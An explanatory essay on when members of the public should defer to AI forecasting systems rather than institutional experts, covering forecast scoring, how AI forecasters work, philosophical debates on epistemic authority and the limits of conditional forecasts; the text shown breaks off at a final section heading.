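# When the Public Should Defer to Aggregated AI Forecasts over Institutional Experts

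## Forecasts, scores and the problem of choosing whom to trust

A probabilistic forecast is a numerical estimate of how likely an event is, made before the outcome is known, such as a 60% chance of rain on Saturday or a 7% chance that a drug wins approval. Members of the public used to get these numbers mainly from official bodies and professional experts. They can now also get them from prediction markets, websites that pool the guesses of thousands of amateurs, and AI systems that research a question and return a probability within minutes. These sources often give different numbers for the same event, so someone without the training to work out the answer has to choose whose number to adopt. Philosophers call it deference when she adopts a number because of who or what produced it, without checking the reasons behind it.

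El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather across the world. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), which the US weather service issued on 12 November, gave the 2026 El Niño about a 60% chance of reaching +2.5°C on a three-month index of sea temperature for October to December, a higher level than any El Niño since 1950. If an AI forecaster gave 85% on the same day, both forecasts would make a record more likely than not, but a farmer deciding how much to pay for flood insurance would act differently on each.

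She should first check that the two numbers really conflict. The official figure changes over time. ECOticias (2026), an environmental news site, reported in October that the same agency put the same event at 83%, so an AI forecast of 85% would have been within 2 points of the agency's figure one month and 25 points away the next. Forecasts may also describe different events. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026), from the World Meteorological Organization, gives a probability close to 100%, but only for El Niño conditions continuing through the winter, so it contradicts neither of the other figures.

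### Resolution and scoring

Resolving a forecast question means deciding, by criteria fixed beforehand, whether the event happened. The El Niño question should resolve easily, because the index is public, the threshold is a number and the window closes on 31 December. Most questions need more careful wording. *Forecast*, the documentation of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, pairs the question of whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates with a rule on how large a cut counts and by what date. It also warns that the clauses people skip, on the official data source or on delays, often decide how a question resolves.

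Some questions never resolve. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of questions that the forecasting platform Metaculus has had to annul at about 8%. In a sample of 100 of the paper's own machine-written questions, a human checker annulled three, one because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Any question that depends on an agency's measurements, including the El Niño question, runs that risk.

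Once the outcome is known, a forecast can be scored, most commonly with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, while someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is p but reports q can expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p.

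One resolved question is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. In the El Niño example, the agency's 60% would score 0.16 if the record falls and 0.36 if it stands, and the AI forecaster's 85% would score 0.02 or 0.72. Even if 60% was exactly right, the AI forecaster would score better six times in ten, because the higher forecast scores better whenever the event happens. Bosse and colleagues point out that telling a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a worse 60% one therefore takes many questions. If the true chance is 70% each time, the better forecaster gains on average 0.01 per question, but on any single question she is either 0.07 ahead or 0.13 behind. About 340 unrelated questions have to resolve before her average lead is two standard errors above zero.

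A Brier score also mixes two abilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives 70% should happen. The other ability is telling likely events from unlikely ones, which Bosse and colleagues call refinement. Suppose that 30 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event 30%. She is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which 30 will happen. A second forecaster gives 90% to twenty events, of which eighteen happen, and 15% to the other eighty, of which twelve happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but scores a better 0.12. Real questions can produce a similar gap. About 29% of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated resolved as yes, so the first forecaster would have scored roughly 0.21 there too, against 0.134 for the best AI model in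 their test. Calibration lets a reader take a probability at face value, but the probability is of little use without refinement.

Leaderboards sometimes convert these scores to a scale that is easier to read. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with skilled human forecasters, uses an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. The best human group scores 68.9. The economist Tim Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster would earn this score by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. On the index, 68.9 is closer to 50 than to 100. The equivalent Brier score, just under 0.10, is closer to a perfect 0 than to the 0.25 for always answering 50%, because squaring shrinks small errors more than large ones.

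### Who produces the numbers

An agency such as the Climate Prediction Center has instruments, models and full-time staff, and its El Niño outlook combines several models from North America and abroad. Where no agency makes forecasts, researchers survey specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a public dashboard of AI forecasts, quotes an expert estimate that the chance of an AI-related catastrophe is 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Knowing a subject does not by itself make someone good at forecasting it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s, and in 2005 he reported that their predictions barely beat chance.

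Tetlock went on to identify people who did much better. These superforecasters have long records of unusually accurate forecasts, and Metaculus pays a similar group, its Pro Forecasters. Such people are scarce, and the blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that hiring a team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Crowd platforms avoid the scarcity by pooling forecasts from everyone who takes part. Metaculus publishes the pooled forecast for each question as its Community Prediction.

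In a prediction market people trade contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents is read as a probability of 60%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that this reading needs some care, citing the economist Charles Manski. In Manski's simple model, every trader stakes the same sum on whichever side she thinks is underpriced. The price then settles where it equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. At 60 cents, 60% of traders put the chance above 60%, but the average belief of all traders could lie anywhere from 36% to 84%. Real traders differ in wealth and caution, so the model does not describe them exactly, but it shows that the price can differ from traders' average belief.

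### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, run by a program that takes it through a series of research steps. Developers call this program a scaffold or harness.

The routine starts from the exact wording of the question and its resolution criteria. Many systems then split the question up. Cassi led the ForecastBench table when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. It writes sub-questions and search queries, fetches recent material and filters it for relevance and date. Splitting seems to help a little. When Bosse and colleagues added sub-questions to their own forecaster, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

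The next step is to search for information, and in the better systems each query depends on what the last one found. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) repeats this step up to ten times, revising a running statement of its belief. For questions about data series, it gets a base rate, which is how often such events have happened before. For questions from prediction markets, it gets the current market price, so part of its output is the market's own forecast.

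The system then repeats the whole process several times, because single runs are unstable. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, found that a run may miss a key article, fix on the wrong base rate, or produce an odd answer by chance. A plain average of many runs is hard to beat. Having a language model read all the runs and choose a final number gave worse results than the average, because the model gave outlying opinions too much weight. The successful method used a supervisor that looked for points on which the runs disagreed and ran further searches to settle them.

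The last step is a statistical correction. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, and Alur and colleagues describe forecasts of about 60% for events whose real chance was nearer 85%. The usual remedy, Platt scaling, takes the logarithm of the odds, multiplies it by a constant, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability, with both constants fitted to past questions. With a multiplier of 2 and nothing added, the odds are squared, so 80% (4 to 1) becomes 94% (16 to 1). Many builders also limit how close the output can get to 0% or 100%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, suggests they do this because one near-certain forecast on a misread question can wipe out a season's gains. FutureSearch keeps its yes-or-no forecasts between 3% and 97%. This suits a tournament, but when someone asks about a rare disaster, a forecast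 of 3% may stand for a far smaller probability.

Alexander tried the finished product in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. After some philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections, he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system used three sub-agents, cited 212 sources, and returned 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A second company's system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording.

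The agreement is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If colds do not halve, 7% will score 0.005 and 8.8% will score 0.008, a difference too small to be informative. The scores will not be available until 2040, and perhaps not even then, because FutureSearch's own rationale listed the lack of routine national surveillance of colds among the obstacles.

### A novice and two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could be justified in trusting one of two rival experts over the other. His novice has no opinions in the field, or none she trusts enough to use, and cannot become an expert before she has to choose. Unlike a scientist judging a colleague, she has no views of her own to test the experts' claims against. John Hardwig had argued that her trust must therefore be blind. Goldman disagreed and listed five kinds of evidence she could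 use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

The arguments help least when the subject is technical. Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which she can, and most of an expert's premises are esoteric. The El Niño bulletin, for example, cites warm anomalies of more than 10°C deep in the eastern Pacific. A lay reader can understand that sentence and still not know whether it supports a forecast of 60% or 85%. If one side keeps answering objections and the other never does, that is some sign that the first knows the subject better. But Goldman warned that a polished performance can mislead, since witnesses can be coached to give one. The warning applies even more to a language model, which can write a fluent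 rationale for almost any number. Harford remarks that experts and language models share a talent for justifying themselves plausibly.

Agreement from others supports a claim only to the extent that they would have disagreed had it been false. Credentials are evidence of the competence of an agency's staff, but an AI forecaster has none, and its nearest equivalent, a place on a leaderboard, is a track record. Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A firm that sells forecasts benefits from looking accurate, and an agency may fear blame for a disaster it failed to warn about, so evidence about interests will not always favour the same side.

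Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. But if she cannot judge claims in the field, how can she tell which past claims were right? He answers that a statement is esoteric only from a given standpoint. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge or a method that the novice lacks, and she can establish this without acquiring either.

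Goldman conceded that a novice could only occasionally find such a record; a juror, for instance, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right. Scored forecasting removes much of that difficulty, because it fixes the claims in advance, resolves them in public and keeps the results. But while one outcome settles whether an eclipse prediction was right, a 60% forecast is compatible with either outcome, so novices can check such forecasts only over a long run of resolved questions. A forecaster can also easily guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, whereas no one could achieve Goldman's favourite feats, such as landing a spacecraft on the moon, by luck.

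There is no track record for the colds question, and there will not be one before the philanthropists have spent their money. The reader has to rely on the record from other questions that have already resolved, most of them much shorter-range, and decide how closely they resemble hers.

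## Whether a forecast should replace your own judgement or be weighed with it

Someone who finds a source with a better track record than her own usually already has an opinion. The farmer thinking about flood insurance has read headlines about El Niño and remembers earlier ones, and she may have put the chance of a record at 30% before learning that the official figure is 60%. If she adopts 60% and stops using her own reasons, she is doing what philosophers call preemption. If she treats the official figure as strong evidence, combines it with her own and settles on, say, 55%, she is following the total evidence view.

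### The case for replacing it

Preemption began as a theory of political authority in the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in 2012. She gives the example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. He may be in a hurry or worried about a ticket, but he doesn't weigh these reasons, because the law's demand replaces them. Zagzebski holds that the fact that an authority believes something likewise replaces a layperson's other reasons for believing or doubting it. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of the view, explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that the layperson still has her other reasons but may not weigh them against the authority's word.

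Most people who defend preemption rely on a track-record argument from Raz. Someone who makes up her own mind first, then gives the authority's answer extra weight wherever they disagree, will sometimes change her mind and sometimes not. Her error rate falls to the authority's where she gives way but stays at her own higher rate where she doesn't, so she can match the authority only by giving way every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats pick green every time and are right 75% of the time. People pick green on about three-quarters of the trials and are right only 62.5% of the time.

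Arnon Keren makes a different argument, based on trust. He says that trusting a speaker means lowering your guard, and that a listener who still weighs her own reasons is guarding against the speaker. Christoph Jäger replies in *Epistemic Authority* (2022) that trust comes in degrees, so a listener can lower her guard partway.

These arguments were mostly about whether to believe something, whereas a forecast is a probability. As Jäger points out, any gap between two probabilities is strictly a disagreement, so preemption would move the farmer to exactly 60% whether she started at 30% or 58%.

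### The case for weighing it

Defenders of the total evidence view include Lackey, Jäger, Katherine Dormandy and Trent Dougherty. Jäger allows that preemption can be right for someone who knows nothing about a question and can consult a highly reliable authority, but Lackey thinks it is never right.

Lackey finds two gaps in the track-record argument. First, even if a layperson should always follow the authority, she need not exclude her other reasons to do so, because she could give the authority's word enough weight to outweigh them every time. Second, always following the authority is not the best policy, because she would do better to follow it except when she knows it is wrong. Zagzebski allows for something like this exception, saying that a patient may stop treating a doctor as an authority if he prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey answers that the patient can see that the prescription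 is absurd only by using what she already knows about pills, which is the evidence she was supposed to have set aside. A forecasting system might similarly give a candidate a 90% chance of winning an election because its search missed the news that he had died. A reader who had heard the news would be foolish to adopt the figure.

Lackey also asks what a layperson should do when two authorities disagree. If each authority's word replaces all her other reasons, she has no reasons left for choosing between them. The simple form of preemption therefore doesn't help a farmer decide whether to trust an agency's 60% forecast or an AI forecaster's 85%.

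Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann have proposed a more careful version, which Hexsel narrows further and defends in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. The layperson adopts the authority's probability and sets aside her own evidence within its field, unless she has reason to believe that the authority ignored some of it. She may still use evidence from outside the field. The argument is that if she gives her own evidence any weight, her probability will differ from the authority's. Since the authority is better at gathering and judging evidence, she has reason to think its number is more accurate, and it would be irrational to prefer hers. Hexsel uses this to answer Lackey's suggestion that the authority's word could simply outweigh everything else. He argues that this can work for a yes-or-no belief, but a probability cannot stay at exactly 60% if the other evidence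 counts for anything. He also borrows Grundmann's reply to the policy of following authorities except when one is sure they are wrong, which is that laypeople are often sure and mistaken, sometimes because they know so little.

Dormandy uses probability theory to argue against preemption. Suppose an authority believes p and a layperson has a separate reason to believe it. If the authority's belief and the layperson's reason are logically independent and neither makes the other less likely, she argues, p is more probable given both than given the authority's belief alone. Defenders of preemption object that the authority will usually have considered that reason already, so a layperson who adds it counts it twice. This is often true, but Jäger recalls a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the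 plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet on a different route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed him, though the instructor had apparently not considered the trainee's reasons, which seem to have been good ones.

Both sides could therefore accept that a reader should use evidence the authority has missed and should not count again what it has already used. They disagree about how often she has evidence it has missed and how well she can recognise that evidence.

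### A worked example

Suppose an authority is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a reader is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that yes and no are equally likely beforehand and that the two make their mistakes independently. They are both right in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of cases and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so when they agree, the authority is right in 48 out of 56 cases, or 86%. The authority alone is right in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases and the reader alone in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, so when they disagree, the authority is right in 32 out of 44 cases, or 73%.

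Under both theories, the reader should back the authority's answer every time. If she sided with herself in a quarter of the disagreements, with no special reason for picking those, her accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%. The theories differ only on how confident she should be. Under preemption, she is 80% sure in every case, which is slightly too sure when she disagrees with the authority and not quite sure enough when she agrees. Under the total evidence view, she is 73% sure when they disagree and 86% sure when they agree. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated over many questions, but weighing her own opinion makes hers more refined and improves her Brier score from 0.160 to 0.156.

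That is a tiny reward for the trouble. It grows as the reader's own ability approaches the authority's:

| Reader's own accuracy | Authority right when they disagree | Authority right when they agree | Brier score if she preempts | Brier score if she weighs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 60% | 73% | 86% | 0.160 | 0.156 |
| 78% | 53% | 93% | 0.160 | 0.124 |

Readers who replace their own judgement with the forecast lose no accuracy if they do no better than chance, but they lose a good deal if they are right 78% of the time. This fits Jäger's remark that we would not normally call a source that is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Most members of the public are near the top of this table on most forecasting questions, but a central bank looking at an AI forecast of inflation may be near the bottom.

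This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose the reader agrees with the authority two times in three, whether or not it is right, because she gets her opinions from news reports that repeat most of what it says. She is still right 60% of the time (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3). But the authority is right 80% of the time whether or not she agrees with it, so her opinion adds no information and preemption gives the better probability. Two equally accurate readers should therefore treat the same forecast differently if one has her own information and the other has only absorbed the authority's. The farmer's 30% probably came from headlines and memory. She has no separate measurements of the Pacific, so she would do well to adopt the official figure unchanged.

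A reader who is right 60% of the time on average may do much better on a few questions. If she is 95% reliable on one of them because she has seen something decisive, and the authority is still 80% reliable, then when they disagree she is right with probability 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or 83%. In that case, weighing the two judgements instead of deferring changes her answer as well as her confidence. But it is hard for her to know whether she really is that reliable on a question or only feels that she is.

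### Lange's conditions for an AI forecast

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange extends this debate to AI. He grants that preemption looks especially attractive here, since some systems are more reliable than any human and improve faster. But he thinks AI also makes preemption's problems worse. Users who see a system succeed repeatedly may come to treat it as infallible and assume it has already considered whatever they know. Systems that select what people read can entrench beliefs in ways that are hard to notice, and they show none of the hesitation or self-doubt that helps people spot a failing expert. And if a system gives a verdict without reasons, a user who has set her own reasons aside is left with no basis for her belief.

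Some of this applies poorly to AI forecasters. Lange's main example is medical diagnosis, where the machine may give a verdict with no explanation or measure of uncertainty. A forecast of 60% includes that uncertainty, and commercial forecasters supply a rationale and a list of sources. His worry about assumed infallibility seems stronger for AI forecasts, because people can easily treat 85% as certain. His worry about entrenchment also seems stronger. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, cites research in which language models influenced users' political beliefs and even their word choice. A reader who has discussed a subject with a chatbot for months may no longer have an independent opinion to weigh against an AI forecast.

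Lange recommends deferring by default to a system with an established advantage, but withholding or reconsidering deference if any of four conditions holds. Because it requires deference unless an exception applies, this rule is close to Constantin and Grundmann's version of preemption, though Lange presents it as a total evidence view. One of his exceptions is almost identical to one of theirs. The four conditions need some interpretation when applied to forecasts.

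The question may lie outside the domain where the system has a record of accuracy. A forecaster's domain is mainly a type of question, defined by how far ahead the event is, how rare it is and where the question came from. The question about colds in 2040 is outside any language model's domain, because none has made a fourteen-year forecast that has since resolved. But human superforecasters have few resolved forecasts that long either, and if the philanthropists deferred to no one, they would have no forecast at all. It seems better to treat a poor match as a reason to trust the source less. If a source's accuracy drops from 80% to 65% on an unfamiliar type of question, it is right in only 55% of its disagreements with the reader who is right 60% of the time, and her own reasoning becomes nearly as reliable as its forecast.

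Signs of systematic bias or recurring error may be a reason not to defer to a forecast. One miss is not enough to show either, but if ten out of thirty unrelated events given an 85% chance failed to happen, chance would be a poor explanation. Four or five failures would be normal, and ten or more would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times. Even a known bias is not always a reason to withhold deference, because developers can correct a regular one, such as language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. Errors that follow no pattern, such as an occasional misreading of the resolution criteria, are more worrying, but a reader can often catch them by comparing the rationale with the exact wording of the question.

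Lange's condition rules out deference when a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees. Two forecasters almost never give identical numbers, so if every difference counted as disagreement, the condition would rule out deference almost everywhere. Two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8% for the colds question, a difference nobody needs to act on. The 60% and 85% for El Niño might matter if the farmer would buy more insurance at 85%. But withholding deference from both sources does not settle how much she should buy. For that, she needs a way to combine the forecasts or a reason to prefer one, which Lange's condition does not provide.

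Finally, the reader may have evidence that the system probably lacked. Suppose that an AI forecaster gives a company an 80% chance of releasing its new product by March, and one of the company's engineers has just watched it fail a safety test that the company has not disclosed. The engineer should not defer, and no sensible version of either theory would require her to. Ordinary readers can ask whether the system's search could have found what they know. Its evidence probably includes last week's newspaper article but not this morning's meeting. This is easier to check with AI forecasters than with human experts, because a reader can look for her fact in the list of sources. If it is missing, she can follow another of Lange's suggestions and ask the system for a new assessment that includes it. She should probably leave out her own estimate, so that the system doesn't simply move its answer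 towards hers.

Lange thought in 2025 that few AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. He required at least sustained accuracy in a field, a way to check reliability continuously, and a way for users to notice when one of the conditions applies. An AI forecaster that publishes its predictions and has them scored every month comes closer to meeting these requirements than a general chatbot, at least for the types of question on which it has a record.

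### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Other philosophers doubt that a machine can be called an authority. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. The objection is that language models have no beliefs, so they know nothing and cannot be authorities. Moti Mizrahi, in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), sets out Rico Hauswald's response. Since people relate to these systems much as novices relate to experts, Hauswald thinks that philosophers must deny the systems authority, credit them with beliefs, or change the standard view. He favors the last option. On his account, deferring to a system means treating its outputs as indicators of truth strong enough for us to adopt the belief they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth.

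Mizrahi rejects this for two reasons. The first is that if language models are machines for producing "bullshit", which philosophers define as talk produced without concern for truth, their outputs do not deserve the respect due to an authority. The second is that the models cannot take responsibility for what they produce. The first argument has some force against a chatbot answering from memory, but less against an AI forecaster whose developers have fitted its probabilities to thousands of past outcomes. The fitting ties the probabilities to the truth, even if the model has no concern for it.

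Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. But they allow that a person who uses such a system successfully can form a hybrid agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. A summary from their side, *New Publication*, issued by IBME, a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich, adds that AI on its own can hold only weak authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think the dispute rests partly on a misunderstanding. They argue that the comparison with human experts was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which it can be without being an expert. They also see no reason why something could not be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

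Most of this makes no difference to a reader who only wants an accurate probability. People rightly consult a barometer, though it has no understanding of the weather. The track-record argument for deference requires only that the source be right more often than the reader. It can therefore support deference to a market price or the median of a crowd, whereas Keren's argument from trust cannot, because it depends on someone giving their word.

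Understanding might still matter when conditions change. A forecaster who knows why inflation usually follows energy prices can recognise when the connection has broken, while a system that has only learned the pattern may keep applying it. Scores from unusual periods would help to show whether AI systems really are worse at this. Responsibility can also affect accuracy in the long run, since people who have to answer for bad forecasts have a reason to improve them. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong as an account of what makes a forecast worth believing, because an accurate forecast would be just as accurate if nobody took responsibility for it. It is more plausible as advice to governments about which forecasts to act on in the public's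 name.

### Whether a novice can use any of these rules

Preemption and the total evidence view both assume that the reader can tell who is reliable. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that only someone who is already an expert can do this. He accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence separate good experts from bad ones, but argues that a novice cannot apply them in the cases where she needs them.

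Agreement among experts, for example, is hard for a novice to assess because she would have to judge how independent it is, and good scientists depend on one another all the time. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and drops hypotheses that conflict with it. Only someone who knows the field can tell whether its members rely on each other sensibly or are just copying one another. Evidence about experts' interests is also hard to assess. Climate sceptics say that climate scientists need alarming results to win grants, and a novice cannot easily weigh one distortion against another. Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgement in another. Philosophers who distrust a physicist for overruling epidemiologists have little reason to expect someone with no training to do better.

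Levy argues that, in practice, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. A person who trusts universities will trust the professor a university employs, and a person who trusts a dissident website will trust the doctor it interviews. Critics took this for radical scepticism about learning from experts. Levy replies in *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) that novices can gain knowledge from experts and hold it rationally, but that the criteria do not provide the foundation Goldman wanted. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements among experts. Grundmann's chapter *Facing Epistemic Authorities* goes further and counts the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking among the causes of widespread distrust in experts. But if Levy is right, telling laypeople to think less for themselves won't help those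 who follow the wrong authority.

Scored forecasting might answer Levy through its track records. His examples are of track records that are hard to judge. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Years after the COVID-19 lockdowns, experts still dispute whether they did more good than harm. Levy accepts that outsiders can easily judge some track records, but says disputes in those cases tend not to last, because people have already used the record to settle them.

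Public scoring removes several of these obstacles because it fixes the claims and the rules beforehand. Judging whether a lead is larger than luck takes some statistics, but the same statistics apply to forecasts of elections, hurricanes and interest rates, whereas Levy's novice would need new expertise for every dispute. The record of AI forecasters is also too new for his slogan to apply, and that may be why people have not used it yet.

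Part of the objection still holds. The reader has to judge whether success on one set of questions will carry over to hers, which can take knowledge of the subject. She also has to trust the people who chose the questions, resolved them and measured the outcomes. This is extended trust, as Levy says, though she has to extend it less far, and people who disagree about a forecast can often agree on a thermometer reading. But Levy notes that climate contrarians accuse scientists of manipulating the temperature record itself, and people who believe that will not accept a score that depends on the record.

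The lockdown dispute shows a different limit. We can check a forecast of how many deaths a country will register by the end of the year against the official count, but nobody can look up how many people would have died that year under the policy the country did not choose.

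## Checking that the question is one a scored forecast can answer

Scored forecasts can't answer many of the questions people care about, including what effect the lockdowns had. Before comparing an AI forecaster with an agency, a reader should check that their track records are relevant to her question. She needs to know whether anyone could determine the answer, whether many similar questions have been resolved, and whether the forecasts on those were made as far in advance as the one she needs. She also needs to know whether she is asking what will happen or what some action would cause.

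### Wording, numbers and horizon

Resolution criteria are clear enough if two people who disagree about everything else would resolve the question the same way. Alexander's question about colds seemed clear, but he notes in his essay for Astral Codex Ten that halving colds could mean halving the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a year. A spray that worked only for people who get six colds a winter could cut the total sharply and hardly change how many people caught at least one. An AI forecaster can answer a question however it is worded, whereas an agency publishes a forecast for an event it has defined itself, so a reader comparing the two should copy the agency's definition into her question. On some subjects, though, experts can agree on the wording and still dispute how the question resolved, as with whether a country's democracy has weakened.

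Many similar questions also need to have resolved, and even a long record may contain few of them. The Climate Prediction Center has issued El Niño outlooks for decades, but no El Niño since 1950 has reached the level in its 60% forecast. Its record shows how well it predicts ordinary El Niños, so the farmer has to assume that this skill extends to an extreme one.

The records of AI forecasters are also short. The comparisons with professional forecasters in *AI forecasting in 2026* come from four quarterly tournaments and a leaderboard, all within a year and a half, so they can't include a question about 2040. The best human forecasters have trouble with long-term questions too, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) lists an imperfect fit with such questions among their limits. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the models' near-superforecaster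 accuracy as a reason to let them forecast catastrophic risks, but that accuracy was measured on questions that have already resolved, so it is weak evidence of how well they can forecast a catastrophe by 2050.

A reader with a long-range question can sometimes replace it with a nearer one. The FutureSearch system gave a 7% chance of halving colds by 2040, then suggested asking about a 25% cut by 2035, which is still nine years away. A better question would be about an early step that halving colds requires, such as starting a large clinical trial by the end of 2027. If that step has a 20% chance, the chance of halving colds can be no higher than 20%.

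### What will happen and what an action would cause

People usually consult a forecast because they have a choice to make, so they tend to ask questions like "If Congress passes this law, how likely is a disaster?" The answer is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event supposing that another happens. Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can be a bad guide to what the law would do.

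For example, FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports a forecast by Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, of how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model gave 62% if Congress paused the training of the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. But Opus 5 gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that this Congress would pass one only after a severe shock. The shock would cause both the law and the damage, which makes it what statisticians call a confounder. The two forecasts therefore don't show that a pause makes a disaster about eight times as likely, though most people would conclude that it does.

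Some invented numbers show how a confounder can produce the whole difference. Imagine 10,000 possible futures, 200 of which contain a shock. Congress passes a pause in 100 of the futures with a shock and 49 of those without. AI causes a billion dollars of damage in 90% of the futures with a shock and 7% of those without, whether or not the pause passes. The pause passes in 149 futures, and damage occurs in about 93 of them, or 63%. It fails to pass in 9,851, and damage occurs in about 773 of those, or 8%. Conditional forecasts of 63% and 8% would therefore be correct, and they are almost identical to the ones Opus 5 gave, even though the pause has no effect on damage.

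Sometimes the outcome causes the action. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight imagines a treaty to cut carbon emissions that has no effect. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding the treaty, emissions are more likely to have risen in worlds with the treaty than in worlds without it. An action can also reveal something about the people who take it. In 2022, traders on a play-money market put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Clashes over the zone might explain the gap, but Dynomight points out that the kind of leaders who would declare one might also explain it. Donors face a milder version of this problem. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, which describes a trial of FutureSearch's system on 18 grant proposals, notes that a gift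 is evidence that a project will succeed, because the donor would not have funded a project she expected to fail.

Forecasters can correct for a confounder they have identified by forecasting the outcome separately with and without it. In the invented example, damage follows a shock 90% of the time with a pause and 90% of the time without one, so the apparent effect disappears. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that an AI forecaster could do this for many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but feasible for a machine. The forecaster still has to include whatever influences both the action and the outcome, and leave out whatever the action itself changes. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but knows of no study of how well it works.

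FutureSearch takes a simpler approach, telling its system to imagine advising the decision maker in person. It limits the method to choices that one person makes soon, with full context, and cannot easily reverse. Its guide *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends this tool when the condition is something users control. The company says it developed the method through practice rather than theory and has not fixed the pause example. Its forecaster has a track record on ordinary questions, but that record does not test its causal answers.

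AI systems have had trouble even with plain conditional questions. Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before his November 2026 essay. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

To test causal forecasts, researchers need to see what happens both with and without an action, which they can do in a game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses simulated worlds, and Alexander describes the Institute's work with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. In one pilot, they switched a government to a republic. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, kept roughly its usual Brier score when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing, but did much worse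 when the government really changed, which suggests that the conditional wording did not cause the drop. The paper presents these runs as a demonstration of the method, and success in a game would not guarantee success in forecasting the effects of real laws.

### Why rewording a market contract does not help

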